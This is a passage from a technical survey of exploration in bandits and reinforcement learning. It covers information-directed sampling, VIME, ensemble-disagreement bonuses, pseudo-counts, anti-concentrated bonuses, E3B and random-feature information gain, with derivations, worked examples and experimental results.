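| (0, 1) | 2.06 | 0.303 | 14.0 | **4.1** |

When the noise is equal, IDS takes the diagonal, as an optimistic agent would. When (0, 1) is less noisy, it provides 1.04 nats of information about the diagonal's value instead of 0.303, and IDS takes (0, 1). The optimistic agent still takes the diagonal, because its scores do not depend on the noise in the next observation.

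In a more extreme case, Kirschner and Krause add d noiseless actions to a linear bandit, one for each coordinate of θ, none of which is optimal. Taking each of them once reveals θ exactly in d rounds. An agent that uses optimism or Thompson sampling never takes them if it knows they cannot be optimal.

### Regret in the long run

For a fixed problem with finitely many actions, the best achievable regret eventually grows as c ln T, where c depends on the problem. Kirschner and Krause cite a 2017 proof by Lattimore and Szepesvári that, in linear bandits, optimism and Thompson sampling can both have a constant arbitrarily larger than c.

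An example with two features shows how this happens to an optimistic agent. Let θ = (1, 0) and let the noise have variance 1. The best action, (1, 0), has reward 1, a close rival, (0.99, 0.02), has reward 0.99, and a third action, (0, 1), has reward 0. The rival would be better than (1, 0) if the second component of θ were above ½, so the agent has to rule that out.

- About 8 ln T observations of (0, 1) are enough, at a cost of 1 each, for a total regret of 8 ln T.
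- If the agent uses the rival instead, it needs about 20,000 ln T observations because the signal is 50 times weaker. Each costs only 0.01, but the total regret is 200 ln T.

An optimistic agent stops taking (0, 1) after about 2 ln T observations, when the action's upper limit falls below 1. It has not yet determined whether the second component exceeds ½, so it keeps testing the rival and incurs 25 times the necessary regret.

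*Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) bases the information term on the optimisation problem that defines c. The problem is to find the set of observations that rules out, with the least regret, every θ under which another action would be best. The resulting algorithm achieves the constant c in the long run and is nearly optimal in the worst case over a limited number of rounds.

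For independent win-or-lose arms, Thompson sampling reaches the best constant. Russo and Van Roy conjecture that Bayesian IDS does too, based on simulations of three arms over 10,000 rounds.

### When the size of θ is unknown

The multiplier β includes a term √λ S, where S is an upper bound on the length of θ. The user has to supply S, and a poor choice hurts performance badly. Suder and Laber simulated a linear bandit with five features, where θ had length 5.77. With S = 100, the agent explored far too much in the early rounds. With S = 1, its confidence limits were too narrow, it failed to find the best action, and its regret grew in proportion to T.

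Their algorithm, EBIDS, starts with a loose bound S and tightens it as data arrive. If θ lies in the confidence ellipsoid, it can be no farther from the origin than the ellipsoid's farthest point. The length of the estimate plus the ellipsoid's longest half-axis,

‖θ̂‖ + β/√λ_min(V),

is therefore a valid upper bound, where λ_min(V) is the smallest eigenvalue of V. For an initial period, EBIDS uses a weighted average of two kinds of information. One is Kirschner and Krause's information about the optimistic action, and the other measures how much an observation would shorten the longest axis. After this period, it drops the information about the longest axis and keeps the improved bound.

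If the initial period is long enough and gives enough weight to the longest axis, the later regret bound depends on the true length of θ instead of on S. The algorithm still needs a valid S to start, and the bound for the initial period still depends on S. In simulations of 500 rounds that started from S = 100, EBIDS had the lowest regret of the algorithms that did not know the true length. Its initial period was 50 rounds, and other settings gave similar results.

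### Reinforcement learning

In an MDP, the informative states may be many steps away, so the ratio has to be computed for whole policies. The numerator is the square of a policy's expected regret over an episode, and the denominator is the information the agent would gain from everything it observes during that episode. Minimising this ratio is hard because ordinary planning works backwards through a sum of rewards, one step at a time, and a ratio of two sums does not split into separate steps.

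In *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning*, Hao and Lattimore (2022) avoid the ratio by maximising expected reward plus μ times the information gain. This version, called regularised IDS, treats information as an ordinary exploration bonus that the agent can plan with. They prove the same regret bound for it as for the ratio version.

A short calculation shows why adding can work as well as dividing. Suppose that in every round some policy has an information ratio of at most Ψ. For that policy, regret is at most √(Ψg), and therefore

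Δ − μg ≤ √(Ψg) − μg ≤ Ψ/(4μ),

because the middle expression is largest when √g = √Ψ/(2μ). An agent that minimises Δ − μg does at least as well. If H is the total amount to learn, adding up T rounds gives

E[R_T] ≤ μH + ΨT/(4μ).

Setting μ = ½√(ΨT/H) makes the right side √(ΨHT), the same bound as for IDS. With ten independent arms, Ψ = 5 and H = ln 10, this μ is 23 units of reward per nat for 1,000 rounds and 233 for 100,000. Raw information gain therefore works as a bonus if its weight grows as √T. The lock-out examples in the previous section rule out slower growth. IDS does not need T as an input, because its ratio adjusts the exchange rate between reward and information in each round.

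Hao and Lattimore's basic algorithm learns about the whole environment. They obtain a better regret bound by using a simplified environment as the learning target, since it takes less information to identify. However, this makes the algorithm computationally harder to run.

*Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) applies the frequentist version to neural networks that estimate the long-run value of each action. The spread of predictions across several networks gives the uncertainty s of an action's value, and another network estimates the variance ρ² of the total reward that follows the action. The agent bases its regret estimate on s and its information estimate on ln(1 + s²/ρ²), then takes the action with the lowest ratio. On Atari video games, this method did significantly better than the alternatives tested.

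The method is practical because it treats the choice in each state as a separate bandit problem, so the agent never has to compare whole policies. The information term therefore measures only what the agent would learn about the value of the action being considered, not what else it could learn in the states that action leads to.

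## Estimating information gain with neural networks

The formulas so far rely on a posterior that the agent can compute exactly, such as a Gaussian or a table of counts. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a case where a table would be far too large. The states and actions of a simulated walking robot have 26 dimensions in all, so dividing each dimension into ten bins would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

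A neural network can model such an environment instead, with θ as its weights. But the posterior over thousands of weights has no usable formula, so the agent has to approximate both its beliefs and how much each observation changes them.

### One small update per transition

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) uses a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The network takes a state and action and predicts the next state. Each weight has its own independent Gaussian:

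q(θ) = Πᵢ N(θᵢ; μᵢ, sᵢ²).

At regular intervals, the algorithm fits the means μᵢ and standard deviations sᵢ to a random sample of recent transitions. It uses variational inference, which looks for the q with the smallest KL divergence D(q ‖ p) from the true posterior p.

The algorithm also computes a bonus for every transition from s to s′:

1. It sets up a loss, D(q′ ‖ q) − E ln p(s′ | s, a, θ), where q is the current belief and the average is over weights drawn from q′. The q′ with the lowest loss is the best approximation of this form to the agent's belief after seeing s′.
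2. It takes a single step towards that minimum. At the starting point, q′ = q, the divergence has zero gradient, so the gradient ∇ comes only from the likelihood. The algorithm takes the curvature H only from the divergence, which curves much more sharply than the likelihood. Because the weights are independent under q, H is diagonal and easy to invert. The step is H⁻¹∇ times a step size λ.
3. It estimates the information gain by expanding the divergence to second order, which gives D(q′ ‖ q) ≈ ½λ²∇ᵀH⁻¹∇.
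4. It divides this by a running median of the gains on previous trajectories.
5. It multiplies the result by a constant η and adds it to the environment's reward.

The step serves only to measure the gain. The algorithm then discards it, so it can process many transitions in parallel.

Houthooft and colleagues also show that compression progress, Schmidhuber's later curiosity reward, corresponds to the same divergence with its arguments swapped, if q matches the true posterior. Swapping the arguments made no significant difference in their experiments, because the two divergences are nearly equal for small changes in belief.

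### The elliptical norm inside VIME

The expression ½λ²∇ᵀH⁻¹∇ contains a close relative of the elliptical bonus. Suppose the network predicts a single number, with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let e be the difference between the observed value and the prediction, and let g be the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. If the network is roughly linear in its weights over the range that q considers plausible, the gradient of the loss with respect to the means is −(e/σ²)g. The corresponding entries of H are 1/sᵢ², so the means contribute

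½λ² · (e²/σ²) · u, where u = Σᵢ gᵢ²sᵢ²/σ².

In the linear-Gaussian case, the prediction θᵀφ has gradient φ and the weights have covariance σ²V⁻¹, so the counterpart of u is φᵀV⁻¹φ. VIME's bonus is therefore the squared prediction error times a squared elliptical norm of the network's gradient, with a diagonal matrix in place of V⁻¹.

The agent's prediction has variance σ²(1 + u), which is also the average of e² under its beliefs. With λ = 1, the expected contribution of the means is therefore ½u(1 + u). The standard deviations contribute a further ¼Σᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is the i-th term of u. The mutual information is

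½ ln(1 + u) = ½u − ¼u² + …,

so the two agree to first order. The agreement is good for familiar inputs and poor for unfamiliar ones:

| u | Expected contribution of the means, λ = 1 | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00505 | 0.00498 |
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 55 | 1.20 |

The estimate is too high because the step ignores the curvature of the likelihood and overshoots. An exact Bayesian update moves the means only 1/(1 + u) times as far. Houthooft and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which makes every gain 10,000 times smaller than with λ = 1. This factor cancels when the algorithm divides by the median.

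### The 2016 experiments

Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with very sparse rewards. In MountainCar, the agent receives a reward only when an underpowered car escapes from a valley. In CartPoleSwingup it must swing a pole upright, and in HalfCheetah it must run more than five units forward. The underlying algorithm was TRPO, which improves a policy in small, controlled steps. One baseline explored by adding Gaussian noise to the actions, and another used the Bayesian network's prediction error as a bonus.

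Over 10 random seeds per task, the agent with action noise almost never reached the goal, and the one with a prediction-error bonus also did poorly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. It also made progress on SwimmerGather, where a two-link robot has to learn to swim before it can collect any reward. No earlier method tested with simple exploration had succeeded on that task.

On tasks with more frequent rewards, VIME helped in most cases with three learning algorithms. It made no difference on the easy CartPole task, where following the reward already leads to the best policy. A wide range of η values worked on MountainCar. If η was too high, the agent neglected the external reward, and if η was too low, VIME behaved like the baseline.

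These results were strong for 2016, but the baselines were weak, and none of the tasks included a deliberate source of noise, so they didn't test whether VIME avoids the noise trap.

### Weak points of VIME

VIME rewards the realised gain, which contains the squared error e². If the model's noise variance is right, e² is correct on average. But if the true noise in some state has ten times the standard deviation that the model assumes, the average bonus there is about 100 times too large. The agent also cannot use the bonus to plan a route to somewhere new, because the realised gain can only be computed after a transition has been observed.

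Treating the weights as independent can hide ignorance. Take a linear model with two weights and λ = σ = 1 in the sense of the earlier sections, and suppose the agent has observed φ = (1, 1) 100 times. It has learned the sum of the weights very accurately and nothing about their difference. The independent Gaussians that minimise D(q ‖ p) give each weight a variance of 1/101:

| Next observation | True φᵀV⁻¹φ | With independent weights |
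|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| (1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.020 |

The agent has never tried (1, −1). Trying it would provide 0.55 nats of information, but the agent estimates the gain at 0.01 nats, so it has no reason to prefer (1, −1) to the familiar observation.

Dividing by the median stops the bonus from fading as the model learns, because the median shrinks at the same rate as the gains. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the bonus still fades because the variance of the gains goes to zero, but the variance does so only before the division. For example, if all inputs are equally familiar and the network has one output, the gains are nearly proportional to the square of a standard Gaussian variable. After division by their median, they have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 3.1, however little the agent is still learning.

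Dividing by the median gives information more weight as it becomes scarce. After n observations, this weight has grown roughly as n, whereas matching the calibrated width requires a weight that grows only as √n.

### Disagreement between networks

A simpler way to represent beliefs is to train M networks independently on the same data and treat them as equally likely candidates. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful and can differ elsewhere. The variance s² of these predictions estimates the epistemic variance, which VIME instead calculates from its weights as σ²u.

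The variance also gives an upper bound on the information gain. Suppose each network predicts one coordinate of the next state with Gaussian noise of variance σ². The ensemble's overall prediction is a mixture of M Gaussians, with total variance σ² + s². A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, so the entropy of the mixture is at most ½ ln[2πe(σ² + s²)]. Once the agent knows which network is right, only the noise remains, with entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). Subtracting gives

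I ≤ ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²).

The two sides are equal if the overall prediction is Gaussian, as it is for a Gaussian process. The bound can be loose for a finite ensemble, because identifying one of M networks provides at most ln M nats. For example, if two networks with σ = 1 predict −10 and 10, the bound is 2.31 nats, but the information gain is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

In *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) prove the bound for whole trajectories by summing the terms over all coordinates and time steps. Their algorithm, OPAX, maximises this sum under the most informative dynamics that its confidence limits allow. They prove that the remaining uncertainty goes to zero for Gaussian-process models. Because OPAX has no external reward, it needs no coefficient to convert nats into reward.

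Several exploration methods reward disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. In 2019, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez introduced MAX (model-based active exploration), which plans several steps ahead to reach states where the networks' full predictive distributions disagree. In the same year, Pathak and colleagues used the variance of the networks' predictions directly as a reward. In 2020, Sekar and colleagues published Plan2Explore, which trains a policy to seek disagreement using trajectories simulated by a learned model of the environment. Kandemir and Çelikok note that these bonuses, like VIME's, have no regret guarantees.

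### Tuning the weight during training

*MaxInfoRL* combines the information bound with standard algorithms that learn a policy without planning. One of these is soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for choosing its actions randomly. The new method adds a second bonus, so in each state the policy maximises the average of

Q(s, a) − α₁ ln π(a | s) + α₂ I_u(s, a).

Here Q is the estimated long-run value, the α₁ term rewards randomness, and I_u is the upper bound on the information gain. An ensemble predicts the next state and reward, and the agent uses it only to compute I_u. The paper's formula for I_u omits the factor of ½, which only changes the scale.

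The algorithm adjusts the weight α₂ automatically during training, so users do not have to tune it for each task. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the policy and compares the expected information gain of the two policies. It raises α₂ when the current policy's expected gain is lower than the copy's and lowers α₂ when it is higher. However, this rule does not compare the bonus with the likely error in the value estimates, so it does not make the bonus a valid confidence width.

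The noise level has a large effect on how the bonus fades. The experiments fix σ at 0.001 instead of estimating it, which gives the following values with the factor of ½ restored:

| Disagreement s | Bound on information gain (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.61 |
| 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 |

While s is well above σ, the bonus fades more slowly than the disagreement. It begins to shrink as s², the rate that caused lock-out in earlier examples, only when s falls below σ. Assuming a small noise level therefore delays lock-out. The algorithm also normalises the bonus during training, which further changes its scale.

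The paper proves that repeated updates with a fixed bonus converge to the best policy for the reward plus the bonus. In practice, the bonus changes as the ensemble learns. The theorem also does not show that the final policy is best for the reward alone.

A separate regret bound covers a simplified version for bandits with a Gaussian-process model. In round t, this version picks the most uncertain action with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. If the probability falls as t^(−1/3), reaching one in ten by round 1,000, regret is at most of order γ_T T^(2/3). This bound is weaker than GP-UCB's for smooth functions. It also gives no reason to prefer information gain to an uncertainty bonus, because the same single action maximises both.

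The main experiments used five random seeds on simulated control tasks, including a humanoid with 67 state dimensions and 21 action dimensions. The new method matched or beat plain SAC and four other ways of using an intrinsic reward on every task in the main comparison. One of the four explored for the first quarter of training and then pursued only the external reward. Another used a different rule to adjust the weight on the intrinsic reward, and that weight soon fell to zero.

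The advantage was clearest when large actions carried a penalty. Plain SAC often learned to do nothing, since random actions reduced its reward and rarely led to success. The version with information gain learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. On humanoid tasks where the agent sees only camera images, a related version reached the highest returns its developers knew of for any method without planning.

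Information gain may not be the main source of these improvements. The method still did much better than SAC when a novelty bonus from a randomly initialised network replaced information gain, although not as well as with information gain. Training the ensemble also increased the time for 100,000 steps from 17 to 39 minutes in one implementation and from 5.6 to 7.3 minutes in a faster one.

### When the bonus vanishes

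Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain from a transition goes to zero as data accumulate, if the posterior concentrates on the true θ. This concentration requires a prior that gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the truth, and data that can distinguish the truth from the alternatives. A policy's value with the bonus therefore converges to its value without it.

The second condition is hard to meet for an agent that chooses its own data, because the agent stays uncertain about any part of the environment it never visits. The proof also has a gap. It ends by subtracting the entropy of a point mass from itself to get zero, but for continuous parameters this entropy is minus infinity, so the difference is undefined. The chain rule supports a weaker conclusion, that the average expected gain per observation goes to zero if the total information grows more slowly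 than the number of observations. Even a bonus that fades does not guarantee a good policy, because the agent can still permanently stop choosing the best action.

To plan ahead, Caron and colleagues use the expected gain instead of VIME's realised gain. For an ensemble, this is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, a quantity known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their framework, PTS-BE, works as follows:

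1. A Bayesian model learns to predict the next state and reward. It can be an ensemble, a Gaussian process or a deep kernel, which applies a Gaussian process to features from a neural network.
2. From the current state, the model generates several imagined trajectories.
3. The algorithm adds η times the expected information gain to each imagined reward.
4. It trains the policy on these trajectories and periodically updates the model with real data.

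One test used a noisy version of Mountain Car, in which the noise was either constant or stronger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. Under a random policy, the expected information gain fell towards zero with both kinds of noise, while prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values. Caron and colleagues then compared entropy and information gain as bonuses in PTS-BE, with 20 runs of 1,000 steps:

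| Bonus | Average return, constant noise | Solved, constant noise | Solved, varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | −842 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Expected information gain | −425 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Planning mattered more than the choice of bonus. When the noise was constant, an agent that added either bonus to its real rewards but did not plan scored −1,000 in every run, the same as a random agent.

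Another test used a chain of 50 states with a tiny reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. PTS-BE explored more of the chain and collected more reward than a VIME agent. The VIME agent did not plan, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using expected instead of realised gains. Gaussian processes and deep kernels performed only marginally better than ensembles, and using more than ten networks in an ensemble did not noticeably improve results.

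In mazes, neither planning nor the bonus helped much on its own. In the two hardest mazes, one small and one large, the agent controlled a four-legged robot through eight joints. Only the agent with both planning and the bonus reached the goal in both mazes, after an average of about 7,300 steps in the small one and 15,200 in the large one. All the agents in these two mazes also received a frequent reward for learning to walk.

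### Adding disagreement without the logarithm

SOMBRL, by Sukhija and colleagues, plans with its model's average prediction and adds a bonus equal to a weight times the length of the vector of uncertainties. This takes much less computation than searching through all plausible dynamics, as OPAX does. For Gaussian-process models, they prove that a weight of order √γ_N is enough to make the plan optimistic, meaning that, with high probability, every policy's predicted reward plus bonus is at least its true expected reward. The regret over N episodes is at most of order γ_N^(3/2) √N.

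As in GP-UCB, the bonus in this proof is a standard deviation, and the maximum information gain sets its weight and limits the total regret. The guarantee could extend to neural networks if their disagreement, multiplied by a known factor, were reliably at least as large as their errors. With SOMBRL, a real radio-controlled car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts.

### Information along a whole trajectory

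An agent that plans with disagreement usually scores each imagined step separately, so if it passes the same uncertain junction five times, it counts the same missing knowledge five times. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner et al., 2026) avoids this by using the chain rule. Its reward for each step estimates how much the agent would learn there, given its past data and the earlier steps of the imagined trajectory.

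Let K_tt be the ensemble's total variance at step t, summed over the d coordinates of the predicted state. Let the vector k hold the average inner products between the networks' deviations from the mean at step t and at each earlier step. If K̃ is the corresponding matrix for the earlier steps, with σ²d added to its diagonal for noise, the reward is

r_t = ln(K_tt + σ²d − kᵀK̃⁻¹k).

The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that the earlier steps would already have resolved. Suppose the total variance is 9 at each of two steps and σ²d = 1. CIG gives the first step a reward of ln 10 = 2.30. The second step's reward is ln 1.9 = 0.64 if the networks disagree in exactly the same way as at the first step, and 2.30 again if the disagreements are unrelated. Plan2Explore would give both steps a reward of 9 in either case. These CIG rewards are exactly twice the information gains in a linear-Gaussian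 model with the same variances.

Joseph and colleagues needed a further approximation because of the ln M limit. In principle, a single observation could identify the right network, leaving nothing to learn from later steps. They therefore sum the covariances over the coordinates of the state, which allows more steps to earn a reward. The total is then no longer a strict upper bound on the information gain.

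They compared CIG with six other bonuses on 12 tasks, six in grid worlds and six in continuous control, with five seeds each. CIG was the only method among the best on every task. In one grid world with many rooms, it succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore, which used the same ensemble. In another, a bonus for visiting varied states led to about twice as many successes as CIG. When they added a source of noise to the grid worlds, the methods without an ensemble almost stopped succeeding, while CIG and Plan2Explore continued to make progress.

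All these methods depend on how well a set of trained networks represents what the agent does not know. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Radji and Maillard, 2026) avoids this dependence by returning to the exact formula ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), with fixed random features in place of trained networks.

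## Bonuses from counts and covariances of learned features

Counts and covariance matrices let an agent measure novelty without a posterior over network weights. With a small table of states, the agent can count its visits to each state and use a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the count. In a video game, the same screen rarely appears twice, so a familiar room whose clock has advanced by a second would get the same bonus as a new room. The agent therefore has to count a visit to one screen as a partial visit to similar screens.

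### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive such a count from a density model, which learns from the screens seen so far and assigns a probability to any screen x. Let ρ be the probability of x now, and ρ′ its probability after the model has seen x once more. If the model were a plain tally of N occurrences in n observations, these probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Bellemare and colleagues impose the same two equations on any density model and treat the counts as unknowns:

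ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1).

Substituting N̂ = n̂ρ into the second equation gives n̂(ρ′ − ρ) = 1 − ρ′, so

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

The pseudo-count depends on how much observing a screen x raises its estimated probability. If the probability doubles from 0.010 to 0.020, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it rises only to 0.011, the pseudo-count is about 10, even if that exact screen had never appeared before.

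Bellemare and colleagues tested the idea on *Freeway*, a game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew with the real number of crossings. It stayed well below that number, which was 1,285 by the end.

The size of this gap depends on how fast the density model learns. After n observations, each new one changes a tally's probabilities by about 1/n, and Bellemare and colleagues prove that pseudo-counts settle at a fixed multiple of real counts if the model's changes shrink at the same rate. A model with a constant learning rate doesn't meet this condition. If each observation moves the probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the latest screen, the formula gives N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.001, the pseudo-count of a screen that makes up 1% of all frames levels off at about 10, so its bonus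 never shrinks to zero.

### Prediction gain and information gain

The prediction gain is the rise in the log probability of x after one more occurrence of x:

PG = ln ρ′ − ln ρ.

Rearranging the formula for the pseudo-count gives 1/N̂ = (e^PG − 1)/(1 − ρ′), so a large prediction gain means a small pseudo-count.

To relate this to information gain, Bellemare and colleagues consider an agent with a posterior w over many density models, which predicts with their weighted average. Let w′ be the posterior after one occurrence of x and w″ the posterior after two. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to x and divides by the average prediction. Applying the rule to both occurrences, taking logarithms and averaging over w′ gives

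PG = D(w′ ‖ w) + D(w′ ‖ w″) + the average prediction gain of the individual models.

The first term is the realised information gain, IG. The second is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and neither can the third if no individual model lowers its probability of x after seeing x. Prediction gain is therefore at least as large as information gain. Since e^PG − 1 is at least PG, the full result is

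IG ≤ PG ≤ 1/N̂.

The coin from the background section shows how far apart these quantities are. The table gives their values for a toss that lands heads:

| Belief before the toss | Information gain | Prediction gain | 1/N̂ | 1/√N̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.193 | 0.288 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.141 |
| Beta(5000, 5000) | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |

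Bellemare and colleagues also prove that prediction gain never exceeds 1/√N̂, so a bonus of 1/√N̂ is at least as large as an information bonus with the same weight. The table shows the gap widening as the agent learns. They chose the square root because information gain in a tabular problem shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, which Kolter and Ng had shown to be too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee.

Radji and Maillard cite this work for the claim that a 1/√n bonus "implicitly maximizes information gain", but the theorem only shows that the bonus is no smaller than the gain. The theorem also does not show that 1/√N̂ is a valid confidence width outside the tabular setting. The gain in the theorem is information about how often each screen appears, which depends on the agent's policy, while a VIME agent gains information about how the environment responds to actions.

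Experiments on five hard Atari games used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) and a simple density model that predicted individual pixels. The most striking result was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of traps with very few rewards, where most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to move consistently through 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level. One run was scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames, the highest published score at the time. The agent also used a modified learning target that improved results with or without the bonus, so the bonus does not account for all of this performance.

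### Regressors trained on noise

An elliptical bonus generalises between states through their feature vectors, so it needs no density model, but it does require the matrix V, which has d² entries for d features. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wanted to use features from policy networks with more than a million parameters, for which V would have a trillion entries. Their method, ACB, introduced in *Anti-Concentrated Confidence Bonuses for Scalable Exploration*, estimates the bonus without storing V.

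The method fits a linear regression to pure noise. It assigns each past feature vector φᵢ a random target yᵢ from a standard Gaussian. To account for λ, it adds d artificial data points, each equal to √λ in one coordinate and zero elsewhere, and gives them random targets too. The regression weights are then

w = V⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ.

The targets are independent with variance 1, so the covariance of w is V⁻¹(Σᵢ φᵢφᵢᵀ)V⁻¹. The sum includes the artificial points, so it equals V, and the covariance simplifies to V⁻¹. The prediction φᵀw for a new action is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(φᵀV⁻¹φ), which is the elliptical bonus at β = 1. Where there is a lot of data, the noise averages out and the prediction is close to zero.

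A single regressor is unreliable because its prediction for an unfamiliar action may be near zero by chance. ACB therefore trains many regressors and takes the largest absolute prediction. With 128 regressors, this maximum is between two and four times √(φᵀV⁻¹φ) with about 99% probability.

Ash and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√(T ln A), up to logarithms of T, for an agent that has A actions and redraws every target in each round. But redrawing requires refitting the regressors to the whole history. A version that needs less computation draws each target only once, so the same noise influences both the agent's choices and its later bonuses, which complicates the proof. For this version, they prove a bound only for A unrelated arms. That bound is of order A√T, a factor of √A worse than the best possible rate.

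Their reinforcement learning agent uses the version that needs less computation. Its feature vector is the gradient of the policy network's loss, computed as if the network's most likely action were the correct one. The agent also squares the regressors' predictions, so its bonus approximates a multiple of φᵀV⁻¹φ and, before normalisation, shrinks as 1/n, as information gain does.

Ash and colleagues compared ACB with random network distillation (RND), which trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change, and uses the copying error as its bonus. They report that when agents also received the game's own reward, ACB did at least as well as RND on most of eight Atari games, with five runs each, but RND did better on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

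### A new ellipse for every episode

In many tasks, the agent faces a different map in every episode, so novelty relative to its whole lifetime is a poor guide to exploration. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* examined three methods designed for such tasks and found that all three failed to learn without their count of states within the current episode.

Exact counts have the same weakness here as in video games. The MiniHack tasks, set in randomly generated dungeons, include a time counter in each observation, so no observation ever repeats. Counting only the agent's position worked well on navigation tasks but failed on tasks that required skills such as using magical objects. Counting only the game's text messages worked well on the skill tasks but failed on navigation.

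The paper's own method, E3B, replaces the count with an ellipse:

1. An encoder turns each state into a feature vector φ. It trains together with a network that predicts the agent's action from the feature vectors before and after it. This inverse dynamics model encourages the encoder to keep what the agent can control and ignore things like the time counter.
2. At the start of each episode, the agent resets V⁻¹ to Id/λ.
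3. At each step, it adds a multiple of φᵀV⁻¹φ to the reward.
4. It then updates the inverse directly, which was about three times as fast as inverting V again:

V⁻¹ ← V⁻¹ − V⁻¹φφᵀV⁻¹ / (1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ).

This is called a rank-one update because each step adds the single term φφᵀ to V.

E3B had the best overall results across 16 MiniHack tasks, and it used the full observation without hand-picked features. Its performance there dropped significantly if the encoder was a fixed random network, if the encoder shared its weights with the policy, or if V accumulated over the agent's whole lifetime. In photorealistic simulations of real buildings, an E3B agent trained without external reward revealed much more of unfamiliar buildings than RND did.

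The reset makes sense in Bayesian terms if each new map is a new unknown θ. But it also erases what the agent has learned about rules that stay the same in every episode. The bonus therefore doesn't fade over training, and an agent that understands its environment perfectly still earns a bonus for exploring it again.

A bonus that never fades can change which policy is best. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested E3B on a task with an invisible path. Each wrong step sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it. The table shows the success rate without and with E3B for four of their six network architectures, averaged over ten seeds:

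| Architecture | Reward only for success | Small penalty for leaving the path | Reward for each step of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.17 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.44 → 0.31 |
| RetNet | 0.16 → 0.56 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.61 |
| No memory | 0.06 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.05 → 0.01 |

E3B helped the agents that had memory when the reward gave no guidance or discouraged exploration. When the reward guided them along the path, E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five architectures with memory. The agent without memory gained nothing from exploring, since it could not remember what it had found.

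### Random features that never train

Radji and Maillard keep V for the agent's whole lifetime and avoid learned features altogether. Their bonus, random feature information gain (RFIG), uses D features of the form

√(2/D) cos(ωᵢᵀx + bᵢ),

where x is the state, the entries of ωᵢ are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, and bᵢ is uniform between 0 and 2π. The agent draws these numbers once and never changes them. The inner product of two such feature vectors is close to exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), which is the squared-exponential kernel. A linear model in these features therefore approximates a Gaussian process, in which ℓ sets how far apart two states must be to count as different. Inverting V takes about D³ operations, however many states the agent has seen, while an exact Gaussian process needs about n³ for n states.

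The agent repeats the following steps:

1. It collects a batch of experience. In the experiments, 32 copies of the environment ran for 128 steps each, giving 4,096 states.
2. It rescales the states with a running mean and standard deviation.
3. It gives each state a bonus of ½ ln(1 + φᵀV⁻¹φ), using V from earlier batches.
4. It adds a random 6.25% of the new states to V, or 256 per batch, and recomputes the inverse.
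5. It normalises the bonuses, multiplies them by 0.5, and updates the policy with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

The subsampling keeps the bonus from fading too quickly. It also makes the bonus roughly what the agent would expect to learn if it had seen only a sixteenth of its data.

Radji and Maillard compared RFIG (with D = 1,024 and λ = 1) with RND, VIME and a method that counts states with a learned hash code. They used 32 seeds and a million steps per run on simple control problems, robot locomotion with sparse rewards, mazes and miniature Atari games. RFIG outperformed plain PPO and was competitive with the other bonuses throughout. It did best on sparse HalfCheetah and miniature *Breakout*, while VIME excelled on two other locomotion tasks. All the methods used common default settings, so tuning for each task might have helped VIME and the hashing method more than RFIG.

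The theory supports the approximation less strongly than the experiments do. Radji and Maillard bound the approximation's error by a quantity that shrinks as 1/n, but they assume that λ grows in proportion to n. Under that assumption, the information gain also shrinks as 1/n, even for states unlike any the agent has seen, so the bound does not become tighter relative to the gain. The experiments keep λ at 1. With a constant λ, the bound grows as n², which makes it too loose to be useful for long runs.

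### What a step adds to the steps before it

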